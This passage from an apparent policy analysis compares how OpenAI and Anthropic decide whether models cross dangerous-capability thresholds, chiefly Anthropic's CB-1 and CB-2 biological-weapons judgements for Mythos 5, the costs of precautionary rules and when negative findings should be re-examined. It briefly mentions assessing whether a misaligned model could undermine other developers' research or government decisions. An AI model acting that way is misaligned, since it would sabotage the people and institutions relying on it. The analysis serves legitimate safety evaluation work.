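OpenAI does not use this wording for every threshold. It wrote simply that GPT-5.3-Codex "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". This statement is consistent with the precautionary rule if the evidence ruled out High capability, but the wording alone does not show whether it did.

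### Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons

Anthropic divides chemical and biological weapons risk into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

For CB-1, Anthropic uses much the same rule as OpenAI. It wrote that, given Mythos 5's results, it would classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic took the same approach in 2025, when it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help and so applied stronger safeguards.

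In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It placed the model near the threshold and gave evidence on both sides.

| Evidence that Mythos 5 reached CB-2 | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|
| In the 16-hour exercise, two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that had specialists | The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new |
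| It kept its accuracy on a biological prediction task when given potentially misleading data, while other models got worse | It carried out plans despite flaws that it had noticed itself |
| Some experts received work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant | It gave overoptimistic plans and missed how errors add up over a long project |

Anthropic's decision on CB-2 reads as a judgement about which side had the stronger evidence. Anthropic did not say that it required proof of danger, so it was not quite applying a rule that a threshold counts as not reached until the evidence shows otherwise. But it clearly did not apply the rule it used for CB-1. It accepted that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas", which would make it hard to rule out CB-2.

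Anthropic gave two further reasons for caution about the positive results. AI systems often do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific work from a model takes expertise and repeated attempts. This can be true even if tests are a lower bound, as OpenAI described them, because ordinary users may get less from a model than testers do while skilled users get more. But CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire skilled users, so ordinary users' difficulty is weak evidence that such a team would fail.

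Despite the negative classification, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. A model can do this without replacing the experts, so it can fail to meet the definition of CB-2 and still increase the risk.

Anthropic therefore added safeguards, responding more cautiously than its classification called for. Fable 5 has classifiers that restrict access to advanced biological research, and blocked requests can go to a less capable model. Anthropic kept its existing security for the model itself, although it acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without the safeguards.

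According to MCNAIR, the September assessment of Mythos 5.1 also found that the model was below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says that the public version, Fable 5.1, still has extra safeguards that block certain biological tasks.

### What each rule costs

The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose one developer treats a threshold as reached unless the probability that it has been reached is below 5%, and another treats it as not reached unless that probability is above 95%. At 30%, the first developer applies the safeguards and the second doesn't.

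If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, a developer following Kaur's decision rule would apply the safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%. Waiting for 95% would make sense only if needless restrictions were 19 times as bad as missing a dangerous model. That weighting is hard to believe when the harm is a biological attack, but more plausible when the harm is minor and the restrictions block valuable work. Accepting whichever conclusion has the stronger evidence treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

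Precautions can obstruct legitimate users and delay a model's release. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex go to a less capable model, though OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic. For Astra, OpenAI warned that safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but some of the delay followed the Hugging Face incident, so it was not all due to the classification.

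The precautionary rule also makes a classification less informative. A "High" classification might mean either that a model has a dangerous ability or that nobody could show it lacks one. Once a developer has applied the safeguards, it has less reason to find out which is true. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail when it already has the necessary safeguards. The argument for safety then depends on whether the safeguards work.

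A developer that waits for proof of danger leaves a dangerous model without the extra protection until the proof arrives. The developer can also benefit from weak tests, which rarely produce convincing evidence of danger. The precautionary rule removes the incentive to use weak tests, as do Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's statistical tests, by assuming danger at the start.

Bova and colleagues describe a related risk of motivated reasoning. A developer with a tight deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false alarm, then design new tests to justify the dismissal. This is easier when the burden of proof is on those who think the model is dangerous.

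Even a precautionary rule needs a standard for ruling out danger. No test reduces the probability of danger to zero, so a developer that has not set a threshold in advance, such as 5% or 0.1%, can choose one after seeing the results. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no such threshold when they explained the decisions above.

### When a negative finding should expire

A negative finding applies to a particular system, used in particular ways, under a particular definition of the threshold. It needs review when any of these changes.

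A negative result for one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross the threshold soon. It also judged the successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High, and the next model in the series was the first that it treated as High. A result may also not cover an updated version with the same name. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, it classified them separately and distinguished them from the July versions, which some products still used. Anthropic's September judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cover its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced later.

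A developer can also estimate how long a finding will apply to later models. Suppose the current model scores 30, the danger threshold is 50, and the other figures are the same as in the earlier example. The true score could be 33, which leaves 17 points, or eight and a half months of progress at two points a month. Since the developer needs two months to respond, it should test again within six and a half months. If the rate of progress doubles, the developer should test again within about two months.

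A finding about a model that answers questions does not cover an agent that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent applied to the whole launch, including its tools. A finding may also no longer apply once elicitation methods improve, even if the developer changes nothing. It should therefore list the tools and elicitation methods it covers.

The same model can create new risks when more people use it. Because Fable 5 was released to the public, Anthropic assessed whether a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. These risks had not applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which had restricted access. A larger group of users may also include people who want to misuse the model and have skills that the testers lacked.

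ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded CB-2 before it assessed Mythos 5. The earlier description focused on helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new one requires the model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it thought Mythos 5 could probably help expert teams, so the old wording might have made the negative judgement harder to defend. Comparing findings from before and after such a change requires applying one definition to both.

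Mistakes in the tests are another reason to reopen a finding. While preparing to test Mythos 5, Anthropic found that errors in tool calls had affected its earlier biology results for Opus 4.8. It published corrected scores, which differed only slightly and did not change its assessment. In a strictly staged suite, a similar error in a screen could have ended testing for a model close to the passing score. A developer that finds such an error should therefore rerun the screen on every model the faulty version cleared.
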